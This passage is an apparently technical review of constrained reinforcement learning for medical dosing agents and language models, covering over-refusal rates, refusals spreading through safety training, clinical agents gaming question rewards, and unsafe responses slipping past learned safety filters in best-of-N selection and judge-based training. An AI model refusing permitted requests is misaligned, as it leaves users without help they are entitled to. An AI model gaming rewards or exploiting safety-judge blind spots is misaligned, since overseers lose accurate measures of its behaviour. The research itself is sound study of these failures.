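The cost, the reward and the six measurements that describe the patient's condition all omit blood pressure. An agent that leaves dangerously low pressure untreated incurs a cost only if the patient's lactate or oxygen gets worse as a result. The cost also omits fluid overload. Festor and colleagues penalised both hazards, among others.

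The reward makes the first omission more serious because it penalises the vasopressor dose twice, once as a sign of failing circulation in the penalty for organ failure and once directly. Doctors can reasonably use the dose to score how sick a patient is, because sicker patients need more of the drug. But an agent that controls the dose can improve its score immediately by giving less.

The simulator's physiological equations also seem to favour giving little vasopressor and a lot of fluid. In them, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output, with no direct benefit, while fluids lower lactate and improve both oxygen and urine output. A neural network fitted to each patient's records can correct these equations, so the finished simulator may behave differently.

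Some versions of the agent also choose when to make their next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours later. During training, the cost is calculated only at those decisions, so a rise in lactate that ends before the next decision adds nothing to the cost. Wang and colleagues avoid this gap in their tests by tracking lactate continuously. Lactate was not consistently worse under the agents that chose their own timing, so there is no clear sign that they exploited the gap.

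The cost limit helped most when an agent had trained on a simulator of the same patient. With one algorithm and fixed timing, adding the limit raised the share of time with safe lactate from 93.2 to 97.5 per cent. For agents trained on a whole population and tested on new patients, that share was 91.2 per cent without the limit and 89.2 per cent with it.

In the hypotension environment, the headline safety figure is the share of time with mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. It sets no upper limit on pressure, so it can miss overtreatment, although the environment's cost does count high blood pressure. The table compares agents trained for each individual patient with agents trained on groups of similar patients.

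| Training | Time at 65 mmHg or above | Average pressure | Average lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the individual patient | 77.8% | 69 mmHg | 1.9 mmol/L |
| On similar patients | 76.6% | 81 mmHg | 3.2 mmol/L |

The safety figures are almost equal, but average pressure under the group-trained agents was above the target zone of 65 to 80 mmHg, and lactate was above the safe limit of 2. That combination could mean too much vasopressor, but it could also have other causes, and the results come from only ten simulated patients who differed widely.

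### How far doses moved, and how far to trust the figures

Two of these studies include enough detail to compare the reduction in overtreatment with the increase in undertreatment. In Yuan's trials, for every 10 patients the penalty kept from receiving more than the maximum tolerated dose, 12 to 14 more received a dose below it. In the insulin simulations with ten virtual adults, each hour cut from the time glucose spent below 90 mg/dL came with an extra 1.2 to 1.5 hours above 140 mg/dL.

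These ratios show that the shift can be large enough to matter, but not that the constraints did more harm than good, because an hour slightly above 140 is much less dangerous than an hour far below 90. In both studies the penalised harm came from too much drug, and the policies shifted towards less treatment. The AI Clinician is the main case in which the penalties mostly discouraged undertreatment. Its doses moved towards more treatment, as expected, but the study doesn't show that anyone would have received too much.

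The sepsis results come from applying a policy to old records. When a policy recommends a dose on a patient's second day, the patient's condition reflects the doses that doctors gave on the first. Counts of unsafe choices and sudden jumps therefore describe the advice a policy would give for patients already treated by doctors. If the policy had treated these patients from the start, their conditions might have been different, and the counts could be higher or lower.

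Simulators let a policy treat patients from beginning to end, but the simulated patients can suffer only the harms the designers included. Wang and colleagues add that hospital records show what happened under the treatment each patient received, not what would have happened under another. A simulator can match those records closely and still be wrong about doses that doctors rarely give, which serious overtreatment would often involve.

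## Language models that refuse, refer or ask too much

A language model that refuses a request, like an insulin agent that withholds a dose, prevents the harm that a safety metric usually counts but can leave someone without the help they needed. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the user's request is the state, and the response is the action.

### How Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm

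Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. When people give a single preference for each pair, they have to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer, where a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

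The researchers asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, *R*, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model, *C*. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses, scoring harmful ones above zero and safe ones below.

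Ideally, no response to any request would have a cost above zero. Since that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem in the same form as a CMDP, with *x* for the request and *y* for the response:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

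Training uses the Lagrangian method, with its adjustable penalty weight.

Unlike a count of hours with low blood pressure, this cost can be negative, so a very safe response can offset a harmful one. Nine refusals that score −1 each and one harmful answer that scores 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. If refusing harmless requests had a lower cost than answering them, a model could refuse more of them to offset more harmful answers and still meet the limit.

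After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to test requests fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight. The model evidently didn't learn to refuse everything, but helpfulness comparisons don't measure how many harmless requests it turned down.

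### Why refusing is a cheap way to lower the cost

A model can refuse without understanding a request, whereas a safe and useful answer requires working out what the person wants. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Answering it earns a helpfulness reward *h* and incurs a cost of 1 if the request is harmful, while refusing earns and costs nothing. With a penalty weight λ, refusing scores higher when

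$$p > \frac{h}{\lambda}$$

With a reward of 0.5, the model refuses requests that have more than a 50 per cent chance of being harmful when the weight is 1, and more than a 5 per cent chance when the weight is 10.

Tightening a limit has a similar effect. Suppose 100 requests arrive, of which 60 are plainly harmless, 20 have a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, 10 have a 50 per cent chance and 10 have a 90 per cent chance. Answering all of them would produce 16 harmful answers on average. If every answer earns the same reward, the best policy refuses the most suspicious requests first and stops refusing once it meets the limit.

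| Harmful answers allowed | Requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 0 | 40 | 24 |

Tightening the limit from 5 to 1 prevents four more harmful answers, but the model also refuses 12 more harmless requests. It still answers the 60 plainly harmless requests because refusing them would lose reward without improving the safety metric. That incentive disappears if training includes no harmless requests, or if the reward model assigns no reward for answering them. The model could then refuse all 100 requests and satisfy every limit in the table without losing reward.

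Requiring greater certainty that a model meets its cost limit can add to the pressure towards overcaution. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a margin for sampling error to the measured average cost during training. With 100 responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 2, a 95 per cent confidence margin is about 0.33, so the average must be −0.33 or lower to satisfy a limit of zero. They then test the model on requests held back from training and discard it if it fails.

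Chittepu and colleagues' models were more helpful and more harmless than those trained with earlier methods. But the final test measures only cost, so a model that refused everything would pass if the cost model scored refusals as safe. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that models which prioritise safety may become too conservative.

### How often released models refuse harmless requests

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The researchers used two language models to classify over 7.1 million responses. The table shows results for five models on OR-Bench, a set of unsafe-looking requests, most of which are harmless.

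| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (*r* = −0.032). A high refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model gives harmful answers, though any harm the safety judge missed would distort the second column. The audit covers older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the rates don't describe the newest systems.

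Comparing many models of different quality can hide the trade-off within each one, so the near-zero correlation doesn't mean that stricter safety training has no downside. Each model in the earlier 100-request example would face a trade-off, but a model that was better at recognising harmful requests could do better on both measures than one that was worse at it. The audit is observational, so it can't show what would have happened to Llama-3-8B if its developers had used a heavier penalty.

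Models sometimes seem to refuse a prompt because of its topic, whatever the request. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. In one benchmark, its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.32 per cent of harmless prompts about Jewish people, about twice its rate of 8.61 per cent for all harmless prompts.

### Training that spreads refusals to similar requests

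Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* because they measured the same model before and after safety training. They started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused and applied reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward for responding safely to harmful requests. Training also included harmless requests, either from a general collection or from a set written to resemble the harmful ones.

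| Test | Before training | General harmless requests | Matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI: harmful requests not refused | 84.55% | 0.30% | 9.70% |
| SorryBench: harmful requests not refused | 85.71% | 8.22% | 25.33% |
| JBench-B: harmless requests refused | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench-Hard: harmless requests refused | 16.83% | 98.48% | 57.09% |
| Koala: ordinary requests refused | 5% | 6.67% | 4.44% |
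| GSM8K: school maths problems refused | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When training included general harmless requests, refusals rose sharply for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones but hardly at all for ordinary ones. The general requests probably included few that resembled harmful ones, so the model lost little reward by refusing that kind. OR-Bench-Hard consists of requests that even strong models tend to refuse wrongly, so a 98 per cent refusal rate on it doesn't mean the model refused nearly everything people normally ask.

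Xue and colleagues made the matched set by removing the harmful part of each harmful training request. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a cabinet legally and securely. Training on these requests considerably reduced refusals of harmless requests, but the model also refused fewer harmful ones. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead adds a constraint against refusing safe prompts.

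The way safety was measured also favours refusals. Xue and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A response that steered the user towards something harmless without using such a phrase would therefore count as unsafe.

Even correct labels on such requests may not be enough. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examined supervised training, in which the model copies example responses. The examples told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that looked risky. They tracked the model's preference for refusing one of these harmless requests:

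$$m = \log p(\text{refusal}) - \log p(\text{helpful answer})$$

Each example has a gradient, which gives the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. One small training step on harmful examples changes this preference by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harmful}} \big\rangle$$

where η is the step size and the brackets measure how far two directions agree. The vectors *g*<sub>refuse</sub> and *g*<sub>help</sub> are the gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless request. If the push from harmful examples agrees more with refusing than with answering, the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless request too.

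Chen, Hao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of different harmful examples resembled each other, so their effects on the model added up, while those of risky-looking harmless examples were more scattered. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of request overlapped more in its later layers. This overlap appears in a two-dimensional plot of a much larger space, so it is weaker evidence than the gradient measurements.

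Their remedy removes the shared refusal directions from the updates for risky-looking harmless requests and trains the model to represent those requests differently from harmful ones. It achieved a relative improvement of up to 14.03 per cent on over-refusal compared with the next-best method. The result only suggests how refusals might spread under reinforcement learning, which they didn't use.

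### Rewarding harmful reasoning and a safe answer

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They argue that models refuse ambiguous requests partly because they avoid thinking through the harmful interpretation. On harmful requests, they therefore rewarded the model for harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and for a safe answer, with an automated moderation tool scoring both. They also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests so that the model wouldn't default to refusing.

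In their first version, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. The safety of the answers levelled off early in training, while the reasoning kept getting more harmful. Harmful reasoning then spread to harmless requests, and the answers to those became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this to the answers levelling off before the reasoning did. Once the answers were safe, the reward for harmful reasoning dominated training, and the same model had to handle both kinds of request, with one shared penalty for moving away from its starting point.

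They then tried skipping responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, but the reasoning became less harmful, contrary to their aim. Finally, they gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, each applied only to its own part of the text. Harmful reasoning then increased, but not uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

Kim and Kumar summarise each model with one score that combines the share of attacks it resists with the share of risky-looking harmless requests it answers. The final model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 with the summed rewards and 0.892 when only safe answers to harmful requests were rewarded. The score is a quadratic mean, √((*a*² + *b*²)/2), so for the same average it is higher when the two shares are further apart. A model with 100 per cent on safety and 85 per cent on compliance would score 0.928, slightly above one with 92.5 per cent on both.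 A small rise in the score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model refuses less.

### Referring patients: GPAgentBench-2K

A medical agent can avoid responsibility for a difficult case by sending the patient to someone else. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a general practice using 2,428 real consultations. The agent can question and examine the patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. It ends the consultation by treating the patient or referring them to a specialist.

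Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was trained either with a single reward that combined everything or with a constrained method that assigned separate costs to wrong final decisions and expensive tests. The test set contained 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who should have stayed with a general practitioner.

| | Before training | Single reward | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
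| Missed referrals | 89.6% (180 patients) | 83.6% (168) | 82.1% (165) |
| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% (60 patients) | 28.5% (81) | 26.1% (74) |
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |

A missed referral means that the agent treated a patient who needed a specialist. The constrained version missed three fewer referrals than the version trained on the single reward, and it made seven fewer unnecessary ones. These differences, 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points, could easily be due to chance, because each rate has a standard error of two to three points. Compared with the untrained model, the constrained version missed 15 fewer referrals but made 14 more unnecessary ones.

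The safety cost is 1 for either kind of wrong decision, although Chen, Liu and colleagues regard a missed referral as especially serious. An agent that treated every patient would be wrong in 201 of the 485 cases (41 per cent), while the constrained agent made the wrong final decision in 49 per cent. Treating everyone would therefore be safer by this metric, even though it would miss every referral.

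The constrained version is also closer to a fixed penalty than its name suggests. Its limit on wrong decisions is zero and the measured cost can't be negative, so the penalty weight can never fall during training. Once the weight reaches 6, the cap Chen, Liu and colleagues imposed to keep training stable, it stays there. They note that the method doesn't guarantee meeting the limit, and the agent remained far above it.

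They also tested 16 existing models without further training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 77.1 per cent of necessary referrals and unnecessarily referred 13.4 per cent of the patients it should have kept. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3 per cent of necessary referrals but unnecessarily referred 71.8 per cent of the patients it should have kept. Kimi would score much better on a metric that counted only missed referrals. These models hadn't trained on the benchmark's cost, so their errors aren't evidence that they gamed it.

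### Asking too little, then too much

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied an agent that must decide when it has asked enough. It handles three simulated tasks: reviewing prescription refills, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing how strongly to thin a patient's blood. The agent asks for one finding at a time and then commits to an action. Its reward is

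$$R = U(\text{condition}, \text{action}) - 0.03\,n$$

where *U* is the value of the action for a patient in that condition and *n* is the number of questions. The simulation is simple enough to calculate the ideal policy exactly. In the pain task, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

| Pain task | Questions | Average value | Value in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
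| Trained on the outcome only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| Trained with credit for useful questions | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 |

The rows for the trained agent are averages over three training runs. Training on the outcome raised the average value, but the agent asked fewer questions and did worse in high-risk cases. In one such case, the ideal policy asked for four findings and chose emergency treatment. The trained agent most often asked for one finding and admitted the patient to hospital, earning 0.17 instead of 0.83.

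Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the last column can't show how common such failures are, but it does show how little they can affect the average. Asking about 0.7 fewer questions per patient raises the average by 0.02, while losing 0.062 on each of the two high-risk patients lowers it by only 0.002.

The pattern was similar in a single training run on the refill task, where seven of the 60 patients were high-risk. After learning from example consultations, the agent asked 2.8 questions on average. Further training on the outcome cut this to 1.3 and raised the average value from 0.318 to 0.431, but the value in high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

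To encourage better questions, Murphy and Saenz gave the agent extra credit during training for reducing uncertainty about the patient's condition. If *H* is that uncertainty, the credit over a consultation is

$$\lambda\big[(H_0-H_1)+(H_1-H_2)+\dots+(H_{T-1}-H_T)\big] = \lambda\,(H_0-H_T)$$

The sum telescopes, as it does for potential-based shaping. But the final uncertainty, *H<sub>T</sub>*, remains because the agent decides when to stop, so the credit can change which policy is best. In the blood-thinning task, a useful question lowers *H* by about 0.33 and carries a penalty of 0.03. The ideal policy asks 2.77 questions on average.

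| Credit weight λ | Credit for a useful question | Questions asked | Average value without the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

With a weight of 0.2, the credit is more than twice the penalty for asking, so asking can yield a net gain even when the answer won't change the dose. A weight of 0.1 brought the number of questions close to ideal, but the average value was lower than with fewer questions. The best fixed dose has a value only 0.075 below that of the ideal policy in this task, so there was little to gain from asking. Each row comes from one training run.

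Murphy and Saenz also trained the agent to gather information and to choose an action in separate phases. In the pain task, it ended up asking 5.0 questions on average, more than the ideal policy. An earlier version of the agent did best on the two high-risk patients, but Murphy and Saenz chose that version using the test results, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new patients.

### Gamed metrics and chosen trade-offs

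Most of these shifts match what the training penalised or rewarded. A penalty for each question led to fewer questions, and a large enough reward for information led to more. Training against harmful answers produced more refusals when the harmless examples did little to prevent them. The general practice agent is different because its training counted both kinds of wrong decision equally. It initially missed nearly 90 per cent of the referrals that patients needed, and training moved it towards referral.

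Whether such a shift is specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted. In the example with 100 requests, designers might look at the whole table and decide to allow one harmful answer and accept 15 refusals of harmless requests. That is a trade-off, even if users think it is a bad one. The same behaviour would be gaming if the designers wanted the model to answer those harmless requests but never counted the refusals.

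The clearest case of gaming here is the run in which Murphy and Saenz gave the agent the strongest credit for asking questions. As the agent learned to ask more, the value without that credit, which was their separate measure of what they wanted, fell from −0.022 before training to −0.091. This is a single run, however, and the agent exploited a reward for information rather than a safety metric.

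Training on the outcome alone is harder to classify. The reward combined the patient's outcome with a penalty for questions, and the average reward rose. A designer who thought 0.03 was the right penalty for a question might accept the result. Murphy and Saenz don't, because they also want the agent to gather enough evidence to justify its decision, which the reward doesn't require.

The refusals that Chen, Hao and colleagues studied are not gaming in this sense, because the training examples included explicit instructions to answer. The model failed to learn the behavior its objective specified. The general practice agent likewise failed to meet its limit of zero wrong decisions.

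A refusal rate alone can't show whether a released model is gaming a safety metric, since outsiders rarely know what behavior its developers chose. But comparing it with another model can rule out the explanation that its refusals were necessary for safety. Airavata-7B refused about 50 times as many harmless requests as Qwen-2.5-7B and also gave far more harmful answers.

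## Safety scores that are themselves learned models

People can't check every response a language model writes, so developers often use a second trained model to score safety, as *Safe RLHF* did with its cost model. A learned safety score rates some harmful responses as safe. These errors may be rare among the responses a model usually writes, but they matter more when a system generates many responses and keeps the one that scores best, or when developers train a model to score well.

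### How selection can favour unsafe responses

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that selects among a model's responses without training the model any further. It handles each request in three steps:

1. Draw *N* responses independently from the language model.
2. Score each one with a learned safety filter, and reject those below a threshold.
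3. Score the rest with a reward model, and return the one with the highest reward.

A system that filters responses with a learned safety model, then returns the one with the highest reward, can fail in two stages. First, the filter admits some unsafe responses, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. Picking the highest reward can then favour those responses over the safe ones, which they call amplification. Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion. It does not include cases where the filter rejects every response and the system returns nothing.

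Let *A* be the set of safe responses that the filter admits, and *B* the set of unsafe ones that it admits. For any reward level *t*, the two upper tails are

$$\Psi_A(t) = \Pr\big(y \in A,\ \hat r(y) > t\big), \qquad \Psi_B(t) = \Pr\big(y \in B,\ \hat r(y) > t\big)$$

where *y* is a single response and *r̂*(*y*) is its score from the reward model. Each tail combines how often the model writes an admitted response of that kind with how often such responses score above *t*.

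The system is certain to return an unsafe response if at least one member of *B* scores above *t* and no member of *A* does. The chance of this gives a lower bound on safety hacking:

$$\Pr(\text{safety hacking}) \ \ge\ \big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N$$

If *t* is the highest score that any safe response can reach, then Ψ<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − Ψ<sub>*B*</sub>(*t*))<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose 1 per cent of the model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe one.

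| Responses drawn | Chance of returning an unsafe one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

The reward model matters as much as the filter. Suppose the filter still admits the same unsafe 1 per cent, but only one in a hundred of those unsafe responses scores above some level *s*. Suppose also that a tenth of all the model's responses are safe, admitted and above *s*. With 100 draws, at least one safe response above *s* is almost certain, while the chance of an unsafe one is about 1 per cent. Wachi and colleagues' matching upper bound then limits the chance of safety hacking to about 1 per cent, instead of 63 per cent.

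They also prove that the chance approaches 1 as *N* grows if the unsafe tail is heavier. This means there are thresholds above which the expected number of safe responses among *N* draws shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar result for right and wrong answers. If the scores of each kind follow a bell curve, wrong answers eventually win whenever their scores vary more, even if right answers score higher on average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

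$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}$$

draws, where *g* is the gap between the two average scores divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. If right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 draws. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000. The estimate is rough and ignores how common each kind of answer is, but it shows why a test with a few dozen draws can miss a problem that appears with thousands.

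### Why low average error does not prevent it

A filter's average error describes a typical response. The system returns an exceptional one, chosen because it scored higher than all the others.

Wachi and colleagues prove this with a model that has only two possible responses, a safe one and an unsafe one that it gives with small probability ε. The filter wrongly admits the unsafe response, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. The filter and reward model are both right about the safe response, so their average errors shrink towards zero as ε does. But the system returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the *N* draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup>.

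If ε is one in 10,000, the filter classifies 99.99 per cent of responses correctly, but the chance of safety hacking is still 63 per cent with 10,000 draws and 99 per cent with about 46,000. Greater accuracy gives some protection, because a filter with a hundredth of the errors needs a hundred times as many draws to fail as often. The result is a reason not to rely on average accuracy as search grows, but it does not forecast how every filter will behave, since few systems would draw 46,000 responses to one request.

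Their toy simulation separates the effect of the number of draws from that of the shape of the tails. The filter admits 40 per cent of responses, of which one in 40 is unsafe. Safe responses have a true value of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, and the reward model adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Safety hacking rose from 2.3 per cent with one draw to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. When both kinds of response had the smaller error, it fell to zero by 32 draws. More draws made the system safer in that case because the reward model's scores distinguished better responses from worse ones.

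### What happened with language models

Wachi and colleagues then used 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and ranked those that passed with Beaver, the helpfulness reward model from *Safe RLHF*, and separately with Skywork, another reward model. They used the HarmBench classifier as a proxy for the true safety criterion.

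With one response per request there is nothing to rank, and the safety hacking rate was 9.1 per cent. With 256, it depended on the reward model:

| 256 responses per request | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Safety hacking | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only unsafe responses admitted | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The second and third rows add up to the first, apart from rounding. Drawing more responses made it less likely that the filter admitted only unsafe ones, so the rise under Beaver came from ranking. Both columns used the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels, so the difference between them is strong evidence that the choice of reward model mattered. Beaver may differ because it was trained on helpfulness rankings that disregarded harm.

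With ShieldGemma as the filter instead, and still with Beaver, the rate rose from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent. These figures have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the overall rise is less certain than the shift towards unsafe responses winning on reward. All the rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, and some apparent cases of safety hacking may be classifier errors.

A designer could subtract a learned cost from the reward instead of using it to accept or reject responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this with a penalty weight chosen on a small calibration set to limit expected cost. The method improved the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. But if the cost model underestimates a response's harm, the penalty will be too small, and the response can still get the highest score.

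### Staying close to what the filter admits

If the system picked at random from the admitted responses, its chance of returning an unsafe one would be κ, the share of admitted responses that are unsafe. Drawing more responses would not amplify this chance. Wachi and colleagues prove that a policy close to random selection returns an unsafe response with probability close to κ.

Let π<sup>♯</sup> be the model's distribution of responses after filtering, and π the distribution of responses that the system returns. They measure the distance between the two with

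$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi^\sharp(y)}$$

which is 1 when the distributions are identical and grows as the system concentrates on fewer responses. The bound is

$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\big| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

The bound doesn't contain *N*, so a system that keeps *C* fixed has the same guarantee however many responses it draws. If 1 per cent of admitted responses are unsafe, it works out as follows.

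| *C* | Highest possible chance of an unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 4% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 50 | 71% |

If no two scores tie, always returning the highest-scoring of *N* admitted responses gives *C* = *N*²/(2*N* − 1), which is about half of *N*. The last row of the table shows the case of 100 responses, where the actual chance of returning an unsafe response would be 63 per cent if every unsafe response outscored every safe one.

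To keep *C* small, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes). It adapts a method by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, who proved that picking the best of *N* with an imperfect reward model can get worse as *N* grows, while their regularised alternative does not. The new method applies the idea after a safety filter. It first clips rewards to a fixed range, so that no single extreme score can dominate. It then maximises the average clipped reward minus (β/2)(*C* − 1), where β sets the penalty for concentration. The solution multiplies each admitted response's probability by

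$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tilde r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where *r̃* is the clipped reward and λ is chosen so that the weights average 1. *C* can then be at most 1 plus the width of the reward range divided by β.

Suppose the filter admits four responses, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. These are their chances of being returned:

| Reward | Highest reward wins | cPes, β = 1 | cPes, β = 4 | Random choice |
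|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 58% | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 28% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 22% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 25% |

If the response with a reward of 4 is unsafe, the method lowers the chance of returning it from 100 per cent to 58 or 34 per cent, but not to zero, because nothing in the calculation identifies it as unsafe. If the response with a reward of 1 is unsafe instead, the method with β = 4 returns it 16 per cent of the time, whereas picking the highest reward would never return it.

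In the toy simulation with 8,192 draws, the method cut safety hacking from 99.96 per cent to 1.5 per cent with β = 1, and to 15 per cent with β = 0.02, which concentrates more. But with Skywork, which tended to rank safe responses higher, the method's rate was 8.7 per cent, worse than the 6.8 per cent from taking the response with the highest reward. Lowering κ itself requires a better filter.

### Training against a learned judge

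Unlike selection, training changes the language model and so the responses it writes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training removes harm or moves it to where the safety score misses it.

Jev is a commercial model that reads a response and returns only a probability *p*, here the probability that the response is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Lee and colleagues set a gate at 0.93. A system can accept verdicts at or above that confidence and send the rest to a stronger model. A harmful response that Jev calls safe with at least that confidence is a confident miss. No stronger model checks it, so it falls in the judge's blind spot. They track two rates among responses to harmful requests:

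$$\text{gate-pass rate} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}}, \qquad \text{passed-harm rate} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The gate-pass rate is the share of the remaining harm that is in the blind spot, and the passed-harm rate is the amount of harm in it. An invented example with 1,000 responses to harmful requests shows how the two rates can move in opposite directions.

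| | Harmful responses | Confident misses | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| After training, concentration | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.5% |
| After training, escape | 60 | 24 | 40% | 2.4% |

In concentration, training halves the harm in the blind spot but reduces other harm faster, so the blind spot accounts for a larger share of what remains. In escape, the harm in the blind spot grows. Total harm falls in both cases, so a developer who tracks only the total would miss the difference.

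### Which judges showed which pattern

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps per run. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, decided which responses were harmful but never affected the reward. The researchers compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299, and counted a rise in the passed-harm rate as "escape" if the 95 per cent interval for the rise lay above zero.

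In 11 runs, the reward on harmful requests was 1 − *p*. The passed-harm rate fell in all 11 according to Qwen3Guard, clearly in seven, while the gate-pass rate rose in nine. The results differed when the reward was Jev's probability rounded to 0 or 1, or when WildGuard, an open safety classifier, replaced Jev. The table shows runs on Llama.

| Reward | Reference judge | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
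|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | Qwen3Guard | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev, rounded (run 1) | Qwen3Guard | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev, rounded (run 2) | Qwen3Guard | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| WildGuard, probability | Qwen3Guard | 3% → 55% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
| WildGuard, probability | gpt-oss-120b | 10% → 66% | 0.95% → 2.01% |

Both runs with the rounded reward meet the criterion for escape. But the share of HarmBench test attacks that succeeded fell from 28.7 per cent before training to about 16.5 per cent, so HarmBench alone would have made the reward look successful.

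Rounding removes information that training could use. If Jev gives a harmful response a 5 per cent probability of harm and a refusal 0.1 per cent, the unrounded rewards are 0.95 and 0.999, so the refusal still earns more. After rounding, both earn 1. This tie explains why training would not remove such harm, but not why the harm grew. When measured with Qwen3Guard, the growth was clear only for medical and mental health requests, and gpt-oss-120b showed no clear change there.

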